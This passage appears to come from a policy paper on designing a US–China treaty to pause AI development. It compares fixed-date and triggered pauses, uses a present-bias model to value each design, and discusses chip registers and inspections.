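A pause that starts on a set future date makes the best use of present bias, if the danger allows the delay. Its weakness is that the start could be postponed. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty at first gives the United States and China sole power to amend it, and if they kept that power, they could postpone the start on the day it was due. A rule that amendments take effect only after the next presidential term begins would remove much of the temptation to postpone, although the two states could still agree to replace the treaty.

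The main weakness of a triggered pause is that somebody has to declare that the trigger has occurred. If both governments must agree on this, either can block the pause. An independent technical body could make the declaration instead, and the pause would then start automatically unless both states voted to cancel it. Because both might vote to cancel, the cancellation should also take effect only after a delay. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft has the opposite effect, because those changes expire if nobody acts.

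Negotiators could also combine a fixed date with a trigger, so that the pause begins at whichever comes first. Suppose that the date is just after the next change of government, two years away, and that the trigger has a 10 percent chance of occurring in each year before then. With a β of 0.75, the combined treaty is worth about 1.03 to the signing government, compared with 1.22 for a treaty with only the fixed date. The government gives up a little of this value, but the pause can begin sooner if the danger arrives early.

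Chip registers and inspections would have to start immediately under any of these designs, because a state cannot detect a breach without them. Their burden would also be immediate, so negotiators would need to keep it small or ensure that each government benefits from them during its own term. For example, registers that also helped a government find smuggled chips or stolen models would be useful even if the pause never began.
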